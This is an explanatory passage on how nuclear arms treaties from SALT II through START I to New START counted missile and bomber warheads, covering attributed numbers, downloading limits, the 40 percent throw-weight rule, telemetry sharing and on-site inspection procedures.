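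The American position would also have been awkward. Some Soviet missiles might have carried more warheads in their silos than in any test, and the United States might have wanted to count those at the higher number while asking to count its own missile at the lower one.

Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, made the break-out argument in Washington on 9 December 1987, during a summit between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The State Department's record shows that the Soviet draft would have set warhead numbers "through flight testing". Admiral John Howe proposed instead that the treaty list a number for each type of missile. A Soviet inspector could then pick a launch tube on an American submarine, and the Americans would take out the missile and let him check that it carried no more than the listed number.

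Akhromeyev called this excellent for peacetime, but pointed out that if relations broke down, a country that had tested a missile with more warheads than it declared could quickly add the extra ones. He asked why a government that wanted to deploy a missile with ten warheads would test it with twelve or fourteen. Howe replied that the United States wanted to be able to modernise its missiles and, if necessary, test them with more warheads than it deployed. He added that extra warheads bring extra costs, so adding them would not necessarily be worthwhile even in a more hostile world. Akhromeyev was not convinced, and insisted that the SS-18 had flown with ten warheads and so could not be made operational with more. That would probably not have reassured Americans who believed its bus had already practised releasing fourteen.

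The United States could have tried to avoid a count of twelve by cancelling the remaining twelve-warhead tests. The Congressional Budget Office thought this would give it reasonable grounds for claiming a count of eight, although the Soviet Union could reply that one or two flights and good computer models were enough to prove the missile with twelve. Limiting the remaining flights to eight RVs would probably not have worked, because engineers could have used different places on the twelve-place bus in different flights until they had tested them all. Sullivan feared Soviet engineers would do much the same with the SS-18.

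The study also explained why a better rule was hard to find. A flight-test count can be too low if a government deploys more warheads on a missile than it has tested. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile today, but this does not prevent break-out. Counting the warheads a missile could lift deals with break-out but overstates the number on some missiles. The negotiators were therefore considering an agreed number for each missile type, along with restrictions to make it harder to add warheads.

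The Navy had scheduled the eighth Trident II flight for 10 December, the last day of the summit. Officials told reporters beforehand that the missile would not carry the maximum number of dummy warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Will Test Trident Missile*. The Navy then postponed the flight, citing technical reasons, but administration officials admitted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* that they wanted to avoid the symbolism of a launch while Gorbachev was in town. That report also says the missile had never flown with more than eight warheads, which is probably a mistake, since the two detailed accounts of the September flight give nine.

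The Trident II flew on 11 December with an undisclosed number of dummy warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trident Test Is ‘Flawless’*. *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 1988 yearbook, attributes the decision not to fly twelve to the implications for START and for the size of the submarine fleet. By the time of the flight, a joint statement by Reagan and Gorbachev (Reagan Library, 1987) had put the missile at eight warheads, one fewer than it had carried in September.

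## START I: attributed numbers, downloading and discounted bombers

George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It kept counting each Trident II as eight warheads and set a warhead count for every other type of strategic missile either country had deployed. Some of these counts matched the most RVs the missile had carried in a test, but others were much lower.

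Article II of the State Department's *START Treaty* gave each side seven years to come down to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, which together could count as no more than 6,000 warheads. Missiles could account for at most 4,900 of these, with no more than 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. The heavy ICBM limit in practice allowed 154 SS-18s with ten warheads each, half the Soviet SS-18 force. In September 1990, the date of the first agreed data, the United States had 10,563 warheads under the treaty's counting rules and the Soviet Union had 10,271.

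### A warhead as an entry in the accounts

Neither figure was a count of real weapons. The US government's official commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, describes a "warhead" in START I as "not a physical object, but a unit of account". The treaty's term for the object on the missile is "reentry vehicle" (RV). Each RV counts as one warhead, but a missile can count as more warheads than it has RVs.

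The treaty also counted every deployed silo and submarine tube as holding a missile, even if the missile was away for maintenance, so a country could not lower its total by temporarily emptying its launchers.

The number of warheads attributed to a missile could also be lower than the number it carried. Some Soviet SS-11s carried three RVs, but the crew could not aim them separately, and the two governments agreed to count each SS-11 as carrying one warhead. They did not extend this to future missiles, so a new type with three such RVs would have counted as carrying at least three warheads.

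### Agreed numbers for existing missiles

Article III(4) has one rule for existing missiles and another for new ones. Each missile of an existing type counted as carrying the number of warheads listed for that type in a Memorandum of Understanding, a data set that formed part of the treaty. The table compares those numbers, taken from the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1992), with the maximum number of warheads tested on each type, which the two governments had agreed on for SALT II.

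| Missile | Most RVs tested by May 1979 | Warheads under START I |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 7 | 3 |
| Poseidon | 14 | 10 |
| Trident I | 7 | 8 |
| SS-17 | 4 | 4 |
| SS-19 | 6 | 6 |
| SS-18 | 10 | 10 |
| SS-N-18 (RSM-50) | 7 | 3 |

The three Soviet ICBMs kept their SALT II figures. The American numbers were close to what Lowenthal thought the missiles carried in 1982.

For existing missiles, START I used whatever warhead number the two governments could agree on. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The New START Treaty* (2010) describes these numbers as generally based on the maximum carried in tests. That is true of the Soviet ICBMs but not of Minuteman III and Poseidon, which made up a large part of the American force.

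The two sides were still completing the list at the Washington summit in December 1987, according to the State Department record. The draft statement had all the American numbers but blanks for two older Soviet ICBMs and for the Soviet submarine missiles. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, asked whether the Americans could have the missing numbers by morning, and noted that the SS-N-23 was not on the list. Akhromeyev promised an answer. The final statement, available at the Reagan Library, gives a number for every missile and says that the two sides "proceed from the assumption" that the missiles are deployed with those numbers. So each side had a large say in the numbers for its own missiles. The treaty kept all of these numbers except the one for the SS-N-18.

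The choice of numbers affected which country appeared to be ahead. By START I's count, the Soviet Union had 9,416 missile warheads in September 1990 and the United States had 8,210. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives the total for each type of missile, so the same forces can be recounted with the SALT II maxima. The recount adds 2,000 warheads for Minuteman III and 768 for Poseidon to the American total, and subtracts 384 for Trident I. It adds 896 for the SS-N-18 to the Soviet total. This would give the United States 10,594 missile warheads and the Soviet Union 10,312.

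Moscow had wanted to count by flight tests, but it accepted attributed numbers that were much more favorable to the United States, probably in part because they came with a prohibition and a check. Neither side could produce, test or deploy a missile with more warheads than its attributed number, and the 1987 statement promised procedures for verifying the number on deployed missiles. The prohibition ruled out new tests of Minuteman III with seven RVs, though it could not undo the earlier ones.

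### A stricter rule for new missiles

START I applied the maximum-tested rule to future missile types. Each type would count as carrying the largest number of RVs its owner had flight-tested on it, subject to a minimum based on its throw-weight. This minimum stopped a government from getting a low count by testing a large missile with only one or two RVs.

SALT II only limited the number of release manoeuvres in a test. START I counted each manoeuvre without a release as an additional RV, so a new missile that released six RVs and went through the motions of releasing two more was treated as tested with eight. START I kept SALT II's exception for decoys.

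The strict rule was probably easier to accept here because neither side had a deployed force that it would disadvantage. A government could still keep the count down by testing its new missile with fewer RVs, as Lowenthal had expected the United States to do with the M-X.

A silo or submarine built for a new missile might come under the treaty before the missile had flown. Without a flight test, the missile could not be given a warhead number. The official solution was to declare that the launcher held an existing type of missile and convert the launcher on paper later.

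### Reducing a missile's number

A government might want to keep a missile but put fewer warheads on it, to avoid the shrinking number of targets that had worried Lowenthal. START I allowed this practice, called "downloading", for existing types of missile. Downloading a missile lowered the number of warheads the treaty counted for it, which left room for others under the ceiling.

The danger was that warheads could be put back on a downloaded missile, because a missile designed for more RVs may still have room for them. Article III(5) therefore set conditions on downloading. The treaty does not give reasons for them, but each made a particular kind of upload harder.

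| Condition | Upload risk it reduced |
|---|---|
| No more than 1,250 warheads downloaded at any one time | Limited how many warheads a country could restore across its whole force, to about a fifth of the 6,000 ceiling |
| Only Minuteman III (United States) or the SS-N-18 (Soviet Union), plus two other existing types | Kept spare room to a few known types that the other side could watch |
| No more than 500 of the 1,250 on those other types | Kept most of the allowance for two missiles whose platforms had to be replaced or, by Soviet account, were already gone |
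| No more than four warheads off any one missile | Stopped a country from keeping large, nearly empty missiles that it could refill |
| One number per missile type at each ICBM base, and at all submarine bases on the same ocean | Prevented a refilled missile from passing as one of the permitted fuller ones nearby |
| A new RV platform after a cut of more than two, and after any cut on Minuteman III | Removed the old mounting, so that the owner would need new hardware as well as warheads |
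| No new ICBM with more warheads than the lowest number on a downloaded ICBM, and the same for SLBMs | Stopped a country from using the freed room for new missiles with many warheads (Minuteman III and the SS-N-18 did not trigger this limit) |

The rules on types and bases mattered in practice because a government could use most of its allowance on one type of missile. The United States had 500 Minuteman IIIs in 1990. Reducing each from three warheads to one would have used 1,000 of its 1,250-warhead allowance, leaving 250 for other missiles.

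The Soviet Union had used much of its allowance before it signed. The 1987 statement listed the SS-N-18 with seven warheads. In late 1990 Soviet officials announced that every SS-N-18 now had three, and that they had destroyed the seven-warhead platforms. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, assured the US secretary of state, James Baker, in a letter of 30 December that the new front end could not physically take more than three. The two governments agreed to list the missile at three and count the other four against the Soviet allowance. Across 224 missiles, that used 896 warheads of the allowance and left 354 for other types until the Soviet Union began to retire its SS-N-18s.

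Trident II shows how tight the downloading rules could be. In July 1998 the United States declared 1,920 warheads on these missiles, eight on each of 240. If it had based all the missiles on one ocean, each would have needed the same attributed number of warheads. Removing two from each missile would have used 480 of the 500 warheads that could be downloaded, and removing three would have exceeded the limit.

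In that example, cutting two warheads per missile did not require a new platform, so the Navy could have left the empty places in the missiles and later restored the 480 warheads without new hardware. Where the treaty did require the owner to destroy the platform, the negotiators never defined "reentry vehicle platform". According to the official analysis, each government could decide for itself what to destroy, and the treaty had no measures to verify that it had done so.

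### What inspectors could see on a Trident II

In an RV inspection, a team from the other side looked at the front section of a deployed missile to confirm that it carried no more RVs than its attributed number. This was close to what Howe had proposed to Akhromeyev in 1987. The inspectors did not have to establish the exact number, so a Minuteman III that the treaty listed at three RVs complied even if it carried only one.

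A maximum is easier to confirm than an exact count, but confirming it still caused trouble. Inspectors who visited a Trident II saw a hard cover over the RVs, which was presumably meant to protect details of the design. Because the Navy had designed the missile to carry up to twelve RVs, an inspector had reason to wonder whether the cover could hide more than eight.

The US government addressed these concerns in the Defense Department's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005), which it presented that November to the commission that handled disputes under the treaty. The statement does not name the country that raised the concerns, though it was almost certainly Russia. It repeats the American promise to put no more than eight RVs on a Trident II while the treaty lasted. It also refers to a demonstration at the Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia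 on 7 to 9 February 2005, where American staff showed the inspecting side a measuring device.

From then on, an inspection would include these extra steps:

1. The inspectors view the installed cover for 15 minutes each.
2. Their leader chooses two pairs of inspectors, who examine the device in turn.
3. While each pair watches, base staff measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor.
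4. The inspectors compare both results with a benchmark from the demonstration, which is 23 centimetres for one configuration of the missile and 24 for the other.
5. If both are within three centimetres of the benchmark, the inspectors record the average.

The reasoning seems to have been that if a cover sat where it had in the demonstration, the arrangement beneath it was also the same. The inspectors had evidence about the cover and had to infer the number of RVs from it. Under the agreed wording, they would put an asterisk in the column for the number they had confirmed, with a note saying that they had "indirectly confirmed" that the front section had no more than eight RVs.

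Fourteen years after the two sides signed the treaty, inspectors standing over an open launch tube still relied partly on a promise and a measurement to the nearest few centimetres to confirm a count of eight RVs. An attributed number made their job easier, because they had only to rule out a ninth RV, but they still needed access.

The attributed numbers also did not fall in step with the actual ones. By 2009, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a Trident II carried about four warheads on average and most Minuteman IIIs carried one. The United States had 5,916 warheads under START I's rules but only about 2,202 that it considered operationally deployed. The Russian figures were 3,897 and an estimated 2,504. Partly empty missiles explain only some of the American gap, because START I also counted 100 empty silos and four submarines that the Navy had converted to carry conventional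 cruise missiles.

### Bombers that counted for less than they carried

For bombers, START I went in the opposite direction and deliberately counted too few weapons. SALT II had treated every bomber of a type as carrying the largest number of long-range cruise missiles for which any bomber of that type was equipped, as the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* shows. START I replaced this with a discount:

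- An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could be equipped for up to 20. This applied to the first 150 such bombers.
- A Soviet bomber of this kind counted as eight, although it could be equipped for up to 16. This applied to the first 180.
- Beyond those quotas, a bomber counted as the maximum number of cruise missiles for which its type and variant was equipped. An extra B-52G would have counted as 12 and an extra B-52H as 20.
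- A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it carried.

The American case for the discount rested mainly on air defences. When Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, Nitze and Akhromeyev led a working group on arms. According to the record in the University of Maryland's *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986), Nitze refused to count individual bombs and short-range missiles. He said bombers needed weapons to get through the other side's air defences, and their armament could not be equated with the warheads on an SS-18, which faced no comparable obstacle.

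Speed was another consideration. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XI, START I* records that, from early in the START talks, American officials distinguished between fast-flying and slow-flying systems. A bomber takes hours to reach its target, so it is a poor weapon for destroying silos in a surprise attack. If bomber weapons count for less against the ceiling than missile warheads, a government has some reason to prefer them.

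Akhromeyev did not accept this for cruise missiles. A bomber could launch them from 2,500 kilometres away, which he told Nitze made it no less capable than an ICBM or SLBM. He said that bombers carrying only bombs could count differently, but they had to count, because "a heavy bomber is a heavy bomber". Rowny recalls in his oral history for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that, to his "pleasant surprise", Akhromeyev himself then suggested counting each one as a single weapon. The instructions that Washington sent its negotiators after the summit, now at the Reagan Library, include the same rule.

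The discount suited the United States better. Nitze put the American force at about 550 heavy bombers, and Akhromeyev told him that the Soviet Union planned to have far fewer than 350. If each side filled its final quota with fully equipped bombers, similar numbers of cruise missiles would go uncounted, 1,500 American (150 × 10) and 1,440 Soviet (180 × 8). But the Soviet Union had only 99 bombers of this kind in September 1990, judging by its attributed warheads, so at most 792 of its cruise missiles could have gone uncounted. The rule for bombers above the quota was a compromise to ease Soviet concern about the undercounting.

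The discount also allowed a country to have more than 6,000 weapons under the 6,000 ceiling. Suppose the United States had filled its missile allowance with 4,900 real warheads and used the remaining 1,100 for 110 bombers with cruise missiles, which counted as 10 each. Those bombers could have carried 20 each, or 2,200 in all, for a total of 7,100 weapons. Bombers with only bombs could have raised the total further, since they counted as one warhead each. The 95 B-1s in the American force counted as 95 warheads in 1990.

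START I kept a looser form of the type rule for bombers. If a country equipped one bomber for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, every bomber of that type counted as equipped for them, unless the others were visibly different. A type that had never launched such a missile in a test did not count as equipped for them. The new B-2 could therefore continue to count as one warhead per aircraft as long as the Air Force never test-launched such a missile from it.

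The two governments dropped the discount in their follow-on agreement, the Joint Understanding, which set lower warhead limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, it counted the number of weapons each nuclear bomber was equipped to carry.

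## START I's 40 percent rule: from lifting capacity to warheads

START I set a minimum warhead count for new types of missile, to stop a country from getting a low count by testing a large missile with only a few reentry vehicles (RVs). The rule assumed that RVs took up 40 percent of a missile's throw-weight, and divided that share by the weight of one RV to get the minimum. This is the closest nuclear precedent for assuming an efficiency for declared training compute, because it used an agreed rate to convert throw-weight, which outsiders could measure, into a number of warheads, which they could not see.

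### The formula

Article III(4)(b) of the treaty, in the State Department's text, sets the minimum as follows:

minimum warheads = (0.4 × accountable throw-weight) ÷ weight of the lightest RV flight-tested on that type, rounded down

Accountable throw-weight is the throw-weight the treaty assigned to each type of missile. The treaty counted a new missile as carrying either the minimum set by the 40 percent rule or the largest number of RVs tested, whichever was higher. The rule applied to new missiles that carried several RVs on a front section of an existing design, and to new missiles with a single RV.

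Take a made-up missile with a throw-weight of 2,100 kg. Forty percent of that is 840 kg, which gives these results:

| RVs in tests | Lightest RV tested | Minimum | Warheads counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 kg | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 100 kg | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 200 kg | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 kg | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 500 kg | 1 | 1 |

The owner gained nothing by testing three 100 kg RVs instead of eight, since the missile counted as eight either way. The RV's weight mattered as much as the throw-weight. If the owner had tested only 200 kg RVs, a single flight with a 100 kg RV would have raised the minimum from four to eight.

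A new missile with one RV counted as one warhead only if the RV weighed at least a fifth of the throw-weight, or 420 kg in this example. If the RV was lighter, the formula gave two or more warheads. A government also could not test a new missile with many RVs and ask for a lower count later, because START I did not allow downloading on new types.

### Why 40 percent

The official American commentary, published by the Federation of American Scientists, says the Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent so that the formula would not credit a missile with more warheads than it could carry. RVs make up roughly half of the throw-weight on modern missiles, and the rest is the bus, its fuel, guidance equipment and other items. Some inefficient Soviet designs might have used less than half for RVs. The commentary does not give the shares for particular missiles, so it is hard to say whether 40 percent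 was a careful estimate or a round number comfortably below half.

Either way, the 40 percent figure was not a worst-case assumption. If RVs used half of the throw-weight in the example, the missile could carry ten at 100 kg each. Its owner could test it with eight, have it count as eight, and keep room for two more. If RVs used 60 percent, the missile could carry twelve and still count as eight. Better engineering therefore increased the undercount, while an inefficient missile was unlikely to be overcounted.

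Dividing by the weight of an RV was essential because throw-weight alone is a poor guide to the number of warheads. In September 1990 the Soviet missile force had a total throw-weight of 6,626 tonnes and the American force 2,361 tonnes, or about 700 kg for each Soviet missile warhead under the treaty's count and about 290 kg for each American one. Heavier warheads, more single-warhead missiles and less efficient designs could all have contributed to the difference.

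### Measuring what a missile can lift

The same missile can carry a heavier load over a shorter distance, so a throw-weight figure means little without a distance. Besides the 40 percent rule, START I limited each side's missiles to a total throw-weight of 3,600 tonnes. The Soviet Union had to cut its total by 46 percent to meet this limit, while the United States was already below it.

Under the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-Weight*, an existing missile's throw-weight was the greatest shown in a flight test. A new missile's throw-weight was also the greatest shown in a test, but it could not be lower than the calculated maximum the missile could deliver to 11,000 km for an ICBM or 9,500 km for an SLBM. A government therefore could not lower the figure by testing a new missile with a light load.

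The missile's developer did this calculation using its own methods, but it had to assume that each stage started fully fueled and left no more than 1 percent of its fuel unburned in a solid-fuel stage, or 2 percent in a liquid-fuel one. These assumptions made it harder to understate what the missile could lift.

The official commentary on the protocol, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-Weight Protocol*, explains other precautions. The protocol normally counted everything that separated from the missile's final stage, even test instruments. A government might try to evade this rule by dropping a dead weight just before the engine shut down, so that the flight showed how the missile performed with a heavier load than the one counted. The protocol therefore also counted anything released after the final stage came within 1,000 metres per second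 of its final speed. Weight dropped earlier did not count, because it was of little use for testing a heavier payload over a militarily useful range.

Other provisions protected the owner from too high a figure. The first seven flights of a new missile did not count unless one of them showed a throw-weight that exceeded the highest in the later flights before deployment by 20 percent or 250 kg, whichever was less. If the later flights of the example missile reached 2,100 kg, an early flight at 2,300 kg would not count, but one at 2,400 kg would set the figure. The Soviet Union wanted the early flights excluded because its early test missiles carried extra instruments and flew less than their full range, so they might show a throw-weight that the deployed missile could not match.

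The two governments did not settle every question of definition. On some missiles the final stage, rather than a separate bus, releases the RVs, and the protocol counted that stage's weight as throw-weight. American negotiators believed they were writing this provision for one missile, the Soviet SS-N-23. After most of the wording was agreed, the Soviet side declared that it had no missiles of this kind. The United States accepted the more generous definition for the SS-N-23 but reserved the right to object if it was applied to a new or modified missile of similar design.

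The warhead numbers for existing missiles could not go up, so a government that wanted more warheads might modify an old missile and declare it a new type. It could do so if the throw-weight rose by at least 21 percent and the length of the first stage changed by at least 5 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* describes a special condition for missiles derived from the Soviet SS-25, which had already flown more than 10,000 km with its greatest demonstrated load. A derivative had to show its extra throw-weight at 11,000 km, because over a shorter distance it could have achieved part of the increase without much redesign.

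Each side checked the other's throw-weight figures by national technical means. To help with this, a side developing a new missile had to give advance notice of two test flights shortly before deployment. If the other side disputed a figure, the developer's figure stood until the treaty's joint commission resolved the dispute.

### Limits on the weight of RVs

SALT II had already dealt with RV weight, though it used prohibitions instead of a formula. A government that made its RVs lighter could fit more of them on the same missile. For ICBM types that had flown by 1 May 1979, the SALT II treaty set these limits:

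- On a missile with multiple RVs, no RV could be lighter than the lightest already tested on that type.
- On a missile with a single RV and no device for aiming it, the RV could not be lighter than the lightest one on any of that country's MIRVed ICBMs.
- On a missile with a single RV and an aiming device, the RV had to weigh at least half of the missile's throw-weight.

The third limit probably reflected a worry that more RVs could be added later. A missile with an aiming device and one small RV already has much of what it needs to deliver several. A single RV that takes up half the throw-weight leaves little room for others, at least on the American estimate that RVs typically account for about half of a missile's throw-weight.

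START I was more lenient on this point, since a new missile's single reentry vehicle could weigh as little as a fifth of the throw-weight and still count as one warhead. But the treaty could use a formula only because both governments had agreed to release far more information about their tests.

### From encrypted signals to shared tapes

The radio signals that had mattered so much for estimating throw-weight under SALT II are called telemetry. They carry data on, for example, how the engines are performing and when the stages separate.

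SALT II restricted the encryption of missile-test data but did not list the measurements that verification required. The Soviet Union, which encrypted data from its missile tests, could therefore argue that the United States did not need that data.

START I left little room for this argument. Article X required the owner to broadcast all telemetry from every ICBM and SLBM test and, with a few exceptions, banned encryption, jamming and other ways of denying access to it. The owner also had to hand over recordings of the broadcasts and the information needed to interpret them. The original deadline was 50 days after the flight, and the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* gives a later deadline of 65 days.

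One of the most useful items was the acceleration profile, a record of how the speed of the stages and the bus changed during flight. The owner had to supply at least five readings per second, normally accurate to within a tenth of a metre per second squared. The official commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, notes that the profile would help analysts estimate throw-weight and count real and simulated RV releases.

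Suppose, for example, that a bus and its RVs have a mass of 1,000 kg and accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If the bus releases a 100 kg RV and its thrust stays the same, the acceleration rises to about 2.2 because the remaining mass is 10 percent smaller. An analyst can work out that percentage from the two accelerations without knowing the thrust. If the bus only simulates a release, the record shows the manoeuvre without the rise in acceleration.

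Each government could still withhold or encrypt certain measurements on up to eleven flights a year, and a flight with both counted as two. Encryption was allowed only on retired missiles and on two flights a year of one existing type, and it could cover only the front section and its contents after they had separated from the bus or final stage. The data on the stages and the bus, which mattered most for the 40 percent rule, had to stay readable.

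The owner still decided what to measure. If it had no relevant flight measurements, it could base the acceleration profile on its engineers' estimates, although the commentary considered this unlikely. The other side could compare the profile with its own radar and satellite observations, so giving a false profile would have carried some risk.

### Fundamentally new designs

The 40 percent figure came from experience with missiles that release their RVs one after another from a bus. A new way of carrying and releasing RVs might devote a much larger or smaller share of the throw-weight to the RVs themselves. START I therefore required the two governments to agree in the joint commission on whether the rule applied to any missile with multiple RVs and a front section of a "fundamentally new design".

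They defined such a design by agreeing on what would not qualify, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A front section was not fundamentally new if it had the essential features of an existing design, if a bus released the RVs in sequence towards different targets, or if the missile's final stage released them. The other side also had to be able to confirm by national technical means that the design was new.

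Until the two sides agreed, the missile counted as carrying the largest number of RVs tested on it, with no minimum from the 40 percent rule. This was a weakness because the example missile, if it had a fundamentally new front section and had flown with three RVs, would count as three even if it had room for ten or more. Its owner would have had little reason to hurry the talks, because the low number would stand until the two sides agreed.

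The treaty limited this exception to two such missile types per side for as long as the treaty remained in force. Apart from the overall ceilings, it did not limit how many missiles of those types each side could deploy. The exception could therefore have produced a large undercount, and it applied to the missiles for which past experience was the poorest guide.

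## New START: counting the warheads actually on missiles

New START, which Barack Obama and his Russian counterpart, Dmitry Medvedev, signed in Prague on 8 April 2010, counted each missile as the number of RVs on it at the time of counting. It had no 40 percent rule because it gave missiles no attributed numbers. A Minuteman III with one RV counted as one warhead, and two Trident IIs in neighbouring tubes could count as three and five.

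### Why attribution no longer suited either side

By 2009, the United States had more than twice as many warheads under START I's counting rules as it actually deployed. Pifer (2010), a retired American diplomat then at the Brookings Institution, explains in *New START* why Washington wanted to drop those rules. The Air Force planned to leave one warhead on each Minuteman III. The Navy loaded different numbers on different Trident IIs and planned to continue, which meant that no single number per missile type could describe the force.

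Under New START's ceiling of 1,550 warheads, START I's fixed warhead numbers for each missile type would have severely restricted US forces. Suppose the United States kept 400 Minuteman IIIs, the low end of its plans, and 12 submarines loaded with 24 Tridents each. At three warheads per Minuteman and eight per Trident, these 688 missiles would count as 3,504 warheads. START I's full downloading allowance would have reduced that to 2,254 at best. With actual counts, the same missiles and 12 bombers fit under the ceiling if each Minuteman carries one warhead and the Tridents average just under four.

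Pifer writes that neither government still felt it needed to influence how the other structured its forces, so New START also dropped the special limits on heavy and mobile ICBMs.

Flight tests mattered much less under the new rule, since the number of RVs a missile had flown with no longer affected its count. The treaty provided for sharing telemetry on at most five launches a year. According to Pifer, senior American officials said they did not need telemetry to monitor the limits, but negotiated for some because senators cared about it. Russia was reluctant to share more, since it was testing two new missiles while the United States was flying old ones that Russia had watched many times.

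### Three limits, and what an empty silo counted as

| Limit | What counted towards it |
|---|---|
| 1,550 warheads | RVs on deployed ICBMs and SLBMs, plus one warhead for each deployed nuclear bomber |
| 700 deployed systems | ICBMs and SLBMs in their launchers, plus deployed nuclear bombers |
| 800 systems in all | ICBM and SLBM launchers, loaded or empty, plus all nuclear bombers |

Both countries had seven years to get down to these numbers, and both did so by February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service.

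START I counted nearly every launcher as loaded until its owner eliminated it, so empty silos and converted submarines stayed in the American total. The State Department's verification bureau explains in *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010) that START I also counted some submarine missiles in storage bunkers as "deployed" but not others stored next to them, because the treaty's total depended on the number of tubes at sea and in port.

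Under New START, an empty launcher counted as non-deployed. When a Trident submarine went into a long overhaul and the Navy removed its 24 missiles, the warheads stopped counting toward the 1,550 limit and the missiles stopped counting toward the 700 limit. The 24 tubes still counted toward the 800 limit. Adding two submarines in overhaul would bring the force in the example above from 700 systems to 748.

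New START replaced START I's presumption with notifications and spot checks. Each country had to report within five days whenever it loaded a missile into a launcher or removed one. Every missile had a unique identifier that inspectors could read, and a shared database tracked its movements. When visiting a missile base, inspectors could also choose one launcher declared empty and look inside. The two governments had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by the time the treaty expired, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told NPR in *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026).

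### How inspectors counted the RVs on a missile

Each side could make ten visits a year to the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases. The American government's official commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, describes how a visit to an ICBM base would go:

1. The team lands at an agreed airport and names the base it wants to see within about four hours.
2. Within another hour the host has to freeze the base. Nobody may open a silo, move a missile off the site or start work on its RVs.
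3. The host gets the team to the base within 24 hours of its choice.
4. An escort hands over a written list with the number of RVs on every deployed missile based there.
5. The team leader then chooses one missile.
6. Inspectors confirm by satellite positioning that they are at the right silo, and watch its rim from the moment the door opens until the crew has removed the front section.
7. The crew prepares the front section out of sight and puts covers over the RVs. Each inspector gets up to 15 minutes to count them, from no more than five metres away.

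The order of steps 4 and 5 matters most. The host has to commit to a number for every missile before it knows which one the inspectors will open, so any false entry on the list could be caught. If one missile in five carried more RVs than declared, inspectors making ten random picks would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If it were one in twenty, the chance would fall to 40 percent. The real odds in any single year were lower, because some visits went to bomber bases and inspectors couldn't reach submarines on patrol. But a country that cheated for years would face new picks every year.

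Under START I, inspectors only had to check that a missile did not carry too many RVs. New START required the count to match the declared number exactly, and it needed clearer rules for the covers that had caused trouble on the Trident II. The Navy could keep its one-piece hard cover, but the cover had to have a separate cone for each RV, and inspectors could measure it before the crew put it on.

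New START kept one presumption about missiles, counting every reentry vehicle as a nuclear warhead even if it held a conventional one. Pifer notes that distinguishing them would have required far more intrusive inspections. Decoys and ballast on a nuclear missile did not count, and if inspectors questioned one, the host could use a neutron detector to show that it was not nuclear.

### The argument over upload

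Akhromeyev had complained in 1987 that an inspector can only vouch for the warheads on a missile on the day of the inspection, and this applied fully to New START. The United States planned to reach the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads mostly by removing warheads from missiles it kept. It would store many of those warheads, at least at first, and the treaty did not limit stored warheads. Pifer thought the United States could return to perhaps more than 3,000 deployed warheads within months. He saw this as an advantage of the treaty because it gave Washington a hedge if Russia cheated.

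The 800 limit was meant to make break-out harder. It restricted spare launchers but not spare warhead places on missiles already in their launchers. In the example force, up to 1,966 warheads that the missiles did not carry would have counted under START I's numbers, but none of them counted under New START.

Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in March 2010 that this spare room was spread very unevenly. Russian missiles were thought to be nearly full, so Russia would have almost nowhere to put extra warheads, however many it had in storage. He expected Russia's whole force to shrink to around 400 missiles and bombers by 2017, fewer than the United States then had in ICBMs alone. He wanted Washington to cut its launchers and its reserve of warheads, but did not call for a return to START I's missile numbers.

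Attribution would have counted the empty warhead places on US missiles as if they were full. It would also have pushed the United States towards fewer missiles with more warheads on each, which Lowenthal had warned about in 1982. Counting actual warheads let the country spread a small number of them over hundreds of silos and submarine tubes, which makes each silo a poor target for a first strike. Actual counts seem to have been the better rule while inspectors could travel, even though the upload problem remained unsolved.

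### Bombers still counted as one

An actual count would not have worked for bombers. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on board from day to day, so every bomber would have counted as zero. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead. The official commentary gives the usual reason for the low number, which is that bombers are too slow for a first strike.

Kristensen called this a "fake" counting rule and worked out what it would do to the forces of the time:

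| | Deployed strategic warheads (his estimate) | Counted under New START | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |

The 1,310 warheads left out of the count were more than Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan had between them. With no separate limit on missile warheads, either country could also use the room that bombers left under the overall limit to put more warheads on fast missiles. According to Kristensen, American officials said they had wanted real numbers for bombers too, but Russia would not allow inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. He asked why, if the number per bomber had to be arbitrary, the treaty did not use ten, as START I had, or twelve, a moderate load.

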